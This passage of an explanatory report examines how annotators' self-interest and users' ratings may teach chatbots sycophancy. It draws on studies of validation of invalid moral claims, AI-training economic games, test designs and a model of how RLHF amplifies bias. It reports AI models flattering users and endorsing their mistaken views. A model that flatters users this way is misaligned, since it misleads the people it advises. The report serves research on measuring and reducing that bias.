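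The overall differences are small, and almost absent in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. They think this weakens the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

That conclusion is reasonable for the datasets as a whole, but the last row is an exception. Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three datasets in which members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and it shows the strongest preference for agreement when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid. The crowdworkers and annotators in the other two showed little or no such preference. One would expect this pattern if users judge more leniently when the verdict concerns them.

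This is still weak evidence for a self-serving bias. Different people asked different questions in each dataset, and a moral claim in Chatbot Arena need not be about the user's own behavior. The category could also be small, since the researchers included any with more than 100 comparisons. When they repeated the grading with two other AI models, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, in only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. The overall differences stayed positive with every grader, but the figure for a single category could change a good deal with a different grader.

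Users' apparent preference for agreement also partly reflects a dislike of unfair criticism. In 6.3 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected answer pushed back without good reason, while in 2.2 percent only the preferred answer did. The difference for unwarranted agreement was smaller and in the opposite direction. Only the preferred answer agreed when it shouldn't have in 10.9 percent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8 percent.

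Users' attitudes also mattered. When people in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, they slightly favored the less agreeable answer. The woman with the $300 might welcome an honest answer if she is unsure what to do, but resent it if she has already made up her mind.

A model may learn to flatter from something other than users' ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. On the *ELEPHANT* measures, the models scored between 75 and 84 percent before preference training and between 74 and 88 percent after it. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. Most of the flattery was already present after the models had learned from example answers. Developers sometimes take such examples from existing models, so earlier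 users' ratings could have influenced the examples indirectly.

### What people say they want

A developer might try to avoid this problem by asking users in advance whether they want honesty or agreement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied how well such stated preferences match people's later ratings. It used the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people first said how much each of seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

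The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer (a typical amount of variation) scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about 2 points higher, and language typical of refusals with ratings about 2 points lower.

People who called a quality important didn't, on average, give more weight to the text feature the researchers had chosen to represent it. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. So a user who says she values honesty may well prefer models with a reputation for it, but her statement is little help in predicting which words or features she will reward in a particular answer.

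One result hints that participants preferred answers they agreed with. Before their conversations, they rated "reflects my values or cultural perspectives" as the least important of the seven qualities, at 54 out of 100 on average. When they later explained why they had chosen an answer, they rated it 67 on average. It was the only quality they rated higher as a reason for choosing than they had in advance. But participants could skip the question when it didn't apply, and many did, which would raise the average among those who answered.

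Chen and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for the small differences in *ELEPHANT*, although their study did not cover flattery or people's judgments of their own conduct. A longer answer has more room for a sympathetic sentence, so people who prefer longer answers will also end up choosing more validation.

### Comfort or moral agreement

Users could also reward approving answers for being pleasant, without changing their minds about what they did. The woman with the $300 might click thumbs-up in thanks for a kind answer and still know that she owes the money.

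The experiments by Cheng, Lee and their coauthors count against part of this explanation. The first one varied tone separately from the verdict, so half of the approving replies and half of the disapproving ones were warm and casual, like a close friend's, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Approval affected how people judged their own conduct, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated the answer's quality and whether they would ask again, but warmth had no clear effect on any of these. Politeness therefore can't explain the higher ratings, and people did change their moral judgment.

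Comfort is harder to rule out, since hearing that one did nothing wrong is comforting even in a flat tone. Comfort could also contribute to a change of mind, because a user who feels relieved has less reason to keep looking for arguments against herself.

The stored preferences fit the comfort explanation better. *ELEPHANT* found a difference in validation but none in framing, and its validation score does not distinguish sympathy from moral approval. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a test of sycophancy that does not penalize empathy, notes that the score flags any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. If the chatbot told the woman that her embarrassment is understandable and that she should offer to return the $300, its answer would count as validating.

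The framing score has problems too. When *FIGS* varied how correct answers were delivered, many of them also scored high on framing. Answers written to score low on all three *ELEPHANT* measures did so, but most failed the *FIGS* test for a suitable amount of validation. A developer who tried to remove flattery by lowering these scores could end up with a cold chatbot.

The experiments and the stored data may also differ because they offered people different choices. The experiments compared approval with blame. Stored pairs usually contain two answers from models that weren't told to approve or blame, and in 40 to 70 percent of the pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, both answers agreed with the user to the same degree. If both answers tell the woman that she can keep the $300, she can only choose between them on tone, length or some other quality. The developer can't tell from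 her choice how she would have rated an answer that told her to pay it back.

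## People who know their choices will train a system

Annotators know that their choices will train a model, so they can consider the finished model as well as the answer in front of them, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-down may be thinking only of the answer. Researchers have studied people in the annotators' position mostly through games for small sums of money, and the results are mixed. In some games, people gave up money when they thought they were teaching an AI system to make offers. In others, many people taught a machine to cheat on their behalf.

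### Giving up money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, such as $10, with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the suggested amounts. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but real responders often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

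In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play 24 rounds as responders. Half of the offers came from an AI system and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of these people that their choices would train an AI system that they would face in a later session. These people also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

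People who thought they were training the AI system rejected more offers of $1 to $3. They might have been trying to get better offers for themselves in the later session, which paid three times as much for each dollar won. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group whose choices would train a system that only other people would face. This group rejected low offers about as often as the group that expected to face the system itself, and both groups rejected more than the comparison group. The published test statistics imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

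This fairness cost participants little money. They received 5 percent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer put 15 cents at risk. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all offers of $1 to $3 gave up about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if fairness cost them more.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited people to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained the AI system before kept up their new behavior, which the researchers describe as a habit. An annotator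 who has spent weeks teaching a model to be fair might likewise answer a later opinion survey differently, even if she knows her answers won't train a model.

It isn't clear what people were trying to do, because the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. In the 2023 experiments, the webcam picture could also have made people feel watched. The comparison group never saw it, so those experiments can't separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing one's choices would train an AI.

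### Fairness from the responder's seat

People can object to unfair treatment of themselves without being impartial. Participants in the 2023 experiments always played the responder, so a more generous AI proposer would always help people in their position.

The second experiment hints that their standard was one-sided. Offers of $4 and $6 out of $10 are equally far from an even split, so someone who cared only about equal shares would object to both equally. People training the AI system accepted $4 less often than the comparison group, but the groups did not differ on higher offers. This is weak evidence, because rejecting $6 costs more than rejecting $4 and few people resent a generous offer.

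The game also left out the hardest part of many moral judgments, which is weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The proposer being trained was a machine, so teaching it to offer more would not take money from another participant. But if annotators teach a chatbot to advise tenants to withhold rent, landlords will bear some of the cost.

A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), reversed the incentive. Treiman, Ho and Kool told some participants that they were training an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from other people. Participants who expected to make proposals to it could profit from accepting low offers both by getting the money immediately and by teaching the system to accept low offers from them later.

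Across three experiments, people training the system rejected unfair offers even when it meant earning less, which counts against the idea that they demand fairness only when it pays. Treiman and colleagues infer that people relied more on intuition than deliberation, since deliberate profit-seekers would have accepted. But someone could also deliberate and decide that fairness is worth a few cents, so rejecting an offer doesn't by itself show that a person acted on intuition.

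### Choosing examples that cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to profit from bad training data. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned as many cents as the number they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

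One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to have a machine report them, and each group instructed it in a different way. People in the training-data group chose among three sets of examples. The reports always matched the rolls in the first set, were sometimes higher than the rolls in the second, and were all sixes in the third. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, to create some of the uncertainty of handing a task to a machine.

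| How participants made their reports | What counted as honest | Honest participants | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% | 90–98% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | Every rule matched report to roll | About 75% | 67–81% |
| Chose training data | Chose the set with accurate reports | About 50% | 43–60% |
| Set a goal on a seven-step dial | Chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 8–19% |

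A second study with 801 people let participants in the machine groups choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

Köbis and his coauthors attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People often pass up a dishonest gain because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as cheats. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has explicitly told the machine to lie, but one who picks a set of examples or turns a dial towards profit can get it to cheat without specifying how. This resembles the "moral wiggle room" of people who avoid learning how their choices affect a partner.

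Confusion is a less likely explanation for the training-data group. In a separate check, the most common expectation about what a machine would learn from each set was correct. The very low figure for the dial is harder to interpret, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A random choice would count as honest about 14 percent of the time on the dial, compared with 33 percent for the three sets of examples. But the main results held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the number of options can't account for the whole pattern.

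Two other results fit the deniability account less well. Honesty fell by about 20 points when people wrote explicit rules, which left them little to deny, and the researchers had not expected this. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which gave them room to be vague. They classified only about 25 percent of their own instructions as asking for any cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues also found no clear pattern in people's answers to questions about guilt and responsibility. The experiments show that how people instruct a machine can greatly change how honest they are, but the reason is less certain.

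Annotation resembles both ends of the table. An annotator gives an explicit verdict on each case, like someone reporting a die roll, but she never states the general rule that the model will learn. The landlord with two apartments could pick the answer that favors landlords in a hundred comparisons without having to write "take the landlord's side".

### A car for other people

Researchers studying self-driving cars had already worried about the difference between what people approve of and what they want for themselves. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys about a car that must either kill several pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 Americans said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

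Most participants still held this view when they imagined being the passenger. In a survey of 259 people, those who pictured a family member in the car with them still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers.

In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves. Most people didn't want the law to require such cars. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

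The surveys asked about hypothetical deaths and purchases, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes towards a new technology might change. Still, the results suggest that the wording of a question can determine whether self-interest affects the answer. Participants' moral judgments mostly favored the pedestrians, but their buying preferences favored themselves. An annotator asked which answer she "prefers" could be giving a moral judgment or a personal preference.

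### What might explain the difference

Participants in these studies differed in whether they gained from unfairness, how openly they had to choose it, and whether the machine would act only for them or for others too. No study varied all three, so any single explanation of all the results is an inference. Two experiments with German students test parts of such an explanation.

Both studies used the dictator game, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other, the receiver, has no say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), dictators made 30 such choices, knowing that an algorithm would learn from these and make one more choice for real money. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), by the same researchers, varied who would bear the consequences. Each group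 had about 30 dictators, and the group in the first row of the table appears in both papers. The percentages cover only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| What the dictator's choices trained | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| An algorithm deciding for the dictator's own pair | 66% |
| The same, with a 50 percent chance of swapping places with the receiver | 58% |
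| An algorithm for the dictator's pair and one for a later pair | 68% |
| The same, with a share of the later dictator's earnings | 73% |
| The same, with a 50 percent chance of sharing in the later receiver's earnings instead | 48% |
| An algorithm deciding only for another pair | 69% |
| An algorithm trained by two dictators, deciding for both pairs | 80% |
| An algorithm trained by 100 dictators | 80% |

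These dictators chose the selfish option most of the time in nearly every group, even though they knew they were training an algorithm. Unlike the responders in the ultimatum game, they stood to gain from unfairness. The experiments had no comparison group that wasn't training an algorithm, so they can't show whether this knowledge made the dictators any fairer.

Simply learning that their choices would affect a later pair made little difference to dictators. The risk of ending up on the receiver's side mattered more. Among dictators who would share in the later pair's earnings, selfish choices fell from 73 to 48 percent when they might get part of the receiver's money instead of the dictator's. Some of the drop was financial caution, but Klockmann and colleagues estimate that dictators gave the receiver's payoff more weight than their own risk could explain. The landlord faces no such risk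 if he never expects to be a tenant again.

How openly people had to choose the selfish option also seems to matter. Köbis and his coauthors kept the possible gain the same while changing how people instructed the machine, so the gain alone can't explain the fall in honesty. The dictators became more selfish when they shared the training with others, from 66 to 80 percent, though with so few participants the true increase could be from about 3 to 26 points. The increase was as large with one other trainer as with 99, which suggests that sharing responsibility with even one person gave people an excuse.

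It is less clear whether people choose more fairly when they set a rule for others. Participants in the car surveys approved of self-sacrificing cars for other people, which suggests that they do. But in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, dictators chose about as selfishly when they trained an algorithm only for another pair as when they trained one for their own (69 and 66 percent). Klockmann and colleagues contrast this result with the car surveys, though their groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 points or more. A direct test would have people choose training data for a machine that reports everyone's die rolls, but Köbis's participants chose only for themselves.

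Most annotators are closest to the last row of the table, as one trainer among many. A landlord whose choices make up a millionth of the data can hardly make the chatbot more favorable to landlords, so he has little reason for the misreporting that theorists study in models of strategic labeling. He can also tell himself that one lenient verdict will do no harm. He may be less tempted by this excuse than the dictators were, since they could keep money from a selfish choice right away. Klockmann and colleagues recommend making people feel responsible for the training data they supply. But a landlord who is told that his choices matter also learns that he can gain by making them in his own favor.

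## Testing a set of judgments for self-serving bias

A developer can test for self-serving bias without knowing the right answer to a case, by changing what the judge stands to gain and keeping the case the same. People can reasonably disagree about whether the woman who kept $300 must tell her roommate, but their answers shouldn't depend on whether they get a share of the money.

### From a list of stakes to a comparison

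The developer first records what each judge stands to gain or lose, before anyone sees a case. A judge who is asked afterwards may describe his stake in whatever way makes his verdict look better. Asking a few days ahead, among other questions, helps keep judges from guessing the purpose.

| Stake | What to find out | How a test could vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Does the judge rent, own or let a home, and what would each answer cost him? | Give some judges a share of the disputed money |
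| Effort saved | Which answer takes less work to submit? | Switch which answer requires a written reason |
| Self-image | Has the judge done something similar? | Ask about the judge's own act or a stranger's identical act |
| Advantage for a group | Which party does the judge identify with? | Swap the parties' affiliations |
| Treatment by a future system | Does the judge expect to use the chatbot, and in what position? | Arrange for only some judges to use the finished system, and tell them |

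The developer then picks one stake and randomly chooses which judges have it. Every judge reads the same case and the same two answers, and the developer compares how often judges with and without the stake pick the answer that benefits the group with the stake.

A gap between the groups could come from something other than motive, so the developer should ask about relevant beliefs and check attention before assigning the stake. It can safely drop inattentive judges at that point. Once the stake is assigned, it should not drop judges for misreading the case, because a stake can itself make people read carelessly, and removing them would hide part of the bias. The developer can still ask factual questions at the end to see whether the groups understood the case differently.

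### Swapping roles

Real landlords and tenants have had different experiences, so their verdicts could differ for many reasons. A role swap instead assigns people at random to the two sides of the same dispute.

Suppose participants do a paid task in pairs, and a flaw in the rules leaves one of them with $4 that the other earned. The one with the money is the actor, the one who earned it is the affected party, and people outside the pair are the outsiders. All of them read the same summary and choose between advice to return the money and advice to let the matter go. The money should be real, since imagined benefits made no difference in Bocian and Wojciszke's short stories.

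Suppose half the outsiders would choose "let it go", and the developer wants to know whether 60 percent of actors would. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the groups don't really differ. It also wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap if there is one. The number of judges needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

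The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the gap squared. The result is about 385, and a slightly stricter formula gives 388, so the developer should plan for about 390 judges per group, or 1,170 for all three roles. Detecting a gap of 20 points would take only about 90 judges per group, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,560.

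The developer can recruit fewer judges if each one decides several disputes, though ten verdicts from one person provide less information than ten from different people. If verdicts by the same judge correlate at 0.1, then 74 judges per group deciding ten disputes each provide about as much information as 390 per group deciding one each.

In a positive result, 60 percent of actors (234 of 390), 50 percent of outsiders (195 of 390) and 40 percent of affected parties (156 of 390) might choose "let it go". The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between actors and outsiders would run from 3 to 17 percentage points. If the groups also did equally well on the factual questions, misreading would be unlikely to explain the differences.

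In a null result, 199 actors (51 percent) and 195 outsiders (50 percent) might choose it. The interval would then run from −6 to 8 points, so the developer could rule out a large bias but not one of 5 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side of the estimate would take about 2,100 judges per group.

A role swap can't fully separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of having a different point of view. The person who lost $4 has a reason to want it back, but she also knows what losing it was like, and Rawls counted that kind of knowledge in a judge's favor.

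### Assigning a benefit at random

A randomised benefit avoids this problem by keeping every judge outside the dispute. Half the judges receive $1 of the $4 the actor kept, and the other half receive $1 from the researchers, so both groups are equally pleased to have been paid. Nobody's payment depends on the verdict. If the first group chooses "let it go" more often, it is probably because they gained from what the actor did.

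The landlord's position is a little different, because he gains from the advice and not from anything the tenant has done. To imitate it, the developer could pay some judges $1 only if most of their group chooses "let it go". But this also gives judges a reason to misreport their views on purpose. Asking again after the money has been settled may help to separate misreporting from bias, since a judge who was misreporting no longer has a financial reason to, though he may repeat his answer to look consistent.

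Varying when people acquire a stake can show whether the stake affects how they take in information. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly assigned people to argue for or against a real ballot proposition. Some learned their side before reading about the proposition and others afterwards. Someone who weighs the evidence impartially should reach the same view in either order. People arguing in favor were more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition, by about 7 percent among those who learned their side after reading and nearly 12 percent among those who learned it before.

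A developer could copy this by telling judges, either before or after they read the dispute, which answer pays them. It should try this only after finding a bias, because comparing two gaps takes many more judges than measuring one. With verdicts near 50 percent, detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps would take about 3,100 judges in each of four groups.

### Asking again after a delay

People sometimes change their moral verdicts even when their stake hasn't changed, and a developer needs to know how often. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' details and positions so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. On average, participants departed from their usual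 answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an earlier study that asked the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Keeping people through repeated sessions is difficult. Of the 1,410 participants in Keswani's study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five.

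Having judges decide the same dispute twice tests for self-serving bias when the stake changes for some of them between sessions. Suppose 400 judges decide the $4 dispute with no stake, and a week later a random half of them receive a share of the money before deciding it again.

| Second session | Switched to "let it go" | Switched to "return it" | Kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share of the money (200 judges) | 18 | 20 | 162 |
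| Share of the money (200 judges) | 32 | 12 | 156 |

Nearly as many judges changed their minds without a share (19 percent) as with one (22 percent), so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Without a share, changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, but with one, there was a net shift of 10 percentage points towards "let it go". A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance only 1 or 2 times in 100.

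### The same verdict without a motive

These designs work because chance decides who has the stake. A developer can't assign apartments at random, and comparing the landlord with other annotators runs into what psychologists call the observational equivalence problem. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true, so a wish and a prior belief can produce the same verdict.

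Two judges can read the same evidence and choose opposite answers because they started with different beliefs, even if neither lets a wish affect the reasoning. Suppose the landlord has seen several tenants lose their homes after withholding rent, and he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it would work for the tenant without heating. Another judge has seen it succeed and puts the chance at 80 percent. Both then read a legal guide and agree that its contents are twice as likely if withholding rent would work as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the landlord's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33 percent, and the other judge's rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89 percent. If each recommends withholding rent only when it will probably work, the other judge recommends it and the landlord doesn't.

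The judges could also disagree about how far to trust the guide. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) makes this argument about people who reject reports on climate change. One person may dismiss a report because its conclusion is unwelcome, while another may want the truth but distrust scientists, and end up with the same belief. Better evidence from a trusted source should move the second person more than the first. A developer could therefore show the landlord the same legal advice from a landlords' association and see whether his verdict changes.

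Experiments can have the same problem if they change more than the motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize two common designs. One describes the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, and the other attributes the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Either change can affect how believable the information is as well as how much people want to believe it. Swapping the parties' affiliations in a dispute carries the same risk.

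Little and Nunnari's other experiment shows that a strong effect can be misleading. Learning that their party supported a proposition moved people's voting intentions more than twice as much as reading a reason in its favor. But it made no difference whether they learned this before or after the other information. They may simply have taken their party's support as a sign that the proposition was good.

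In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler used a better method to separate beliefs from wishes. He first asked people for an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then showed them a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower, and asked them to judge whether the message was reliable. Either message should have seemed equally believable given their own estimate, so any extra trust in the welcome one points to motive. This works well for questions with a numerical answer, but a moral dispute has no true figure to compare with an estimate.

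Hutmacher and colleagues describe a design by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that is easier to adapt. Participants reported what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it, then rated the quality of a study whose results only some of them knew. Both their beliefs and their support for the policy contributed to biased ratings. A developer could ask the landlord to rate a legal guide's reliability before he learns which answer it supports, and compare his rating with those of landlords who already know.

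This still wouldn't fully separate the two, since people may believe something partly because they want it to be true. The landlord may remember the evictions and forget the tenants who got their heating back. Hutmacher and colleagues also point out that experiments can't settle what unbiased reasoning would look like. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is rational to examine an argument more critically when it conflicts with well-founded beliefs, while others think people should judge evidence the same way whether or not they like it. A developer that uses the landlord's answers should say which standard it expects him to meet.

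### When there was no settled preference

Some annotators may have had neither a motive nor a firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM data, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm, but this figure appears to be the sum of two separate results. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. In a simulation described in their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators,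 and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent half therefore changed about 11 percent of verdicts (17 of 150).

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They didn't measure whether someone answered the same question differently. But Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give varied ratings within a theme. Someone who considers every question about self-harm dangerous would look very consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent half gave higher harm ratings on average.

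Ratings of reworded prompts are better evidence of unsettled preferences. Annotators rated three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing, and their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

People may also fail to remember what they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response and described it as their choice. People failed to notice in 91 percent of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so this could partly be poor memory for unfamiliar text, and the original choices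 may still have been genuine. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer, so asking the landlord whether his rent income influenced him is not a reliable test.

Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Chance gives the judge a stake | Same case later, same stake | Same case in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Moves towards the gain | Mostly the same verdict | Mostly the same verdict |
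| Different prior beliefs | No change | Mostly the same verdict | Mostly the same verdict |
| No settled preference | No consistent move towards the gain | Changes in both directions | Often changes |
| Inattention | No consistent move towards the gain | Changes in both directions | Often changes, and attention checks fail |

Real judges can fit more than one row. Kunda's account suggests that a stake should influence judges most when they could justify either answer, and their verdicts are also least stable in those cases. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove some of the people most affected by a stake.

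Random answers also make a real bias harder to detect. If a third of the judges in the role swap answered by tossing a coin, a 10-point gap among the rest would shrink to less than 7 points overall, and the developer would need about 875 judges per group instead of 390.

Repeating some items is a cheap way to find out how common such answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to reliably estimate that annotator's consistency.

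### What a finished dataset can't reveal

Most existing datasets of human feedback have no repeated items, and it is even harder to reconstruct who stood to gain from each judgment. PluriHarms contains unusually detailed information about its annotators, including their income, politics, education, empathy and moral values, but it doesn't record what any of them stood to gain from a verdict.

Without that information, a pattern can have several explanations that the data can't separate. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Their ratings may reflect a personal stake, if they want more protection for themselves, but they may instead understand the harm better or use the scale differently.

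If a developer found that its stored comparisons of answers about rent mostly favored landlords, it couldn't tell from that alone whether many of the annotators were landlords, whether tenants had given the same answers, or whether annotators were guessing what the company wanted. Looking up who owns property would answer the first question, but landlords and tenants would still differ in their beliefs as well as their interests, so a difference between their answers wouldn't be enough to show self-serving bias.

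If the developer can still contact the annotators, it can ask about their stakes and have them judge some of the old cases again with a randomly assigned benefit. This would show how a new stake affects their verdicts now. It wouldn't show which stored verdicts would have been different if the annotators had had nothing to gain, so the developer couldn't use the result to correct individual verdicts.

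## What averaging and training do with the bias

A test may show that having a personal stake shifts people's verdicts by 10 percentage points. The effect on the finished chatbot depends on what happens when the developer pools the verdicts, fits a reward model to them and trains the chatbot to score highly. Pooling removes some self-serving bias almost completely but leaves the rest untouched, and training can make the chatbot nearly always follow a modest lean in the verdicts.

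### Adding a stake to the comparison model

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a judge's choice from the difference between two answers' scores. To allow for self-interest, split each score into two parts. Let *m* be an answer's moral merit, *s* how far the answer serves this particular judge, and *w* how much weight the judge gives to being served. The judge's score for an answer is then *m* + *w* × *s*, and the chance of choosing *b* over *a* is:

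P(*b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*m*(*b*) − *m*(*a*) + *w* × (*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)))))

An impartial judge has *w* = 0, which gives the ordinary formula. The total score difference is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing *b*.

Suppose that, in the case of the woman who kept her roommate's $300, the honest answer (offer the money back) is better than the excusing answer (let it go) by 0.5. The excusing answer gains 1.0 from a judge it excuses, such as the woman herself or someone who once did the same. It loses 1.0 with a judge who was wronged this way, such as the roommate. These numbers are invented, but the laboratory results make effects of this size plausible.

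| Who judges | Choose the excusing answer | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| People it excuses | 62% | 0.5 in favor of the excuse |
| People who were wronged | 18% | 1.5 in favor of honesty |
| Outsiders | 38% | 0.5 in favor of honesty |
| Half excused, half wronged | 40% | 0.4 in favor of honesty |

The even mix comes within 3 points of the outsiders, although nobody in it is impartial. The match isn't exact because the same bias shifts a percentage more when it starts near 50. Here, the stake adds 24 points on one side and subtracts 20 on the other.

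If the developer asks only people whom the answer excuses, the reward model learns to score the excuse higher. Asking more of these people makes the estimate much more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With 100 such judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for their share runs from about 53 to 72 percent. With 10,000, it runs from 61 to 63 percent, which is still more than 20 points above the outsiders' 38 percent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can happen even when annotators work independently.

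### When opposite stakes cancel

The biases cancel only if both sides are present in roughly equal numbers. In a mix of excused and wronged judges, the excusing answer wins a majority once about 72 percent of the judges are excused. If the other judges are outsiders instead of wronged people, it wins as soon as more than half are excused.

The two stakes must also be about equally strong. If the excuse gained 2.0 from the people it serves and lost only 0.5 with the people it harms, an even mix of the two groups would choose it 54 percent of the time. This could easily happen, because the woman has $300 at risk while a wronged judge may only remember an old grievance.

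Finally, for opposing biases to cancel, people with opposite stakes must judge the same question. Suppose landlords and tenants use a chatbot in equal numbers, and each rates the answers to their own questions. The reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, so it can learn to score an answer highly for siding with whoever asked. Each group then gets answers that suit its own interests.

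In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write that a dataset can cover both sides of a debate evenly and still contain the bias, because the bias isn't a general tilt towards one side. They conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken view will tend to prefer answers that share it. They didn't test this, though the conjecture fits the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions.

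User feedback on personal conflicts resembles the top row of the table, because only the person who asked rates the answer.

### How training exaggerates a lean

The reward model's scores change the chatbot's behavior by more than the original votes might suggest. Shapira and his coauthors analyze the usual training objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting version. In the simplest case, every excusing answer scores higher than every honest one by the same gap *g*. Training then changes the odds of an excusing answer as follows:

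new odds = old odds × exp(β × *g*)

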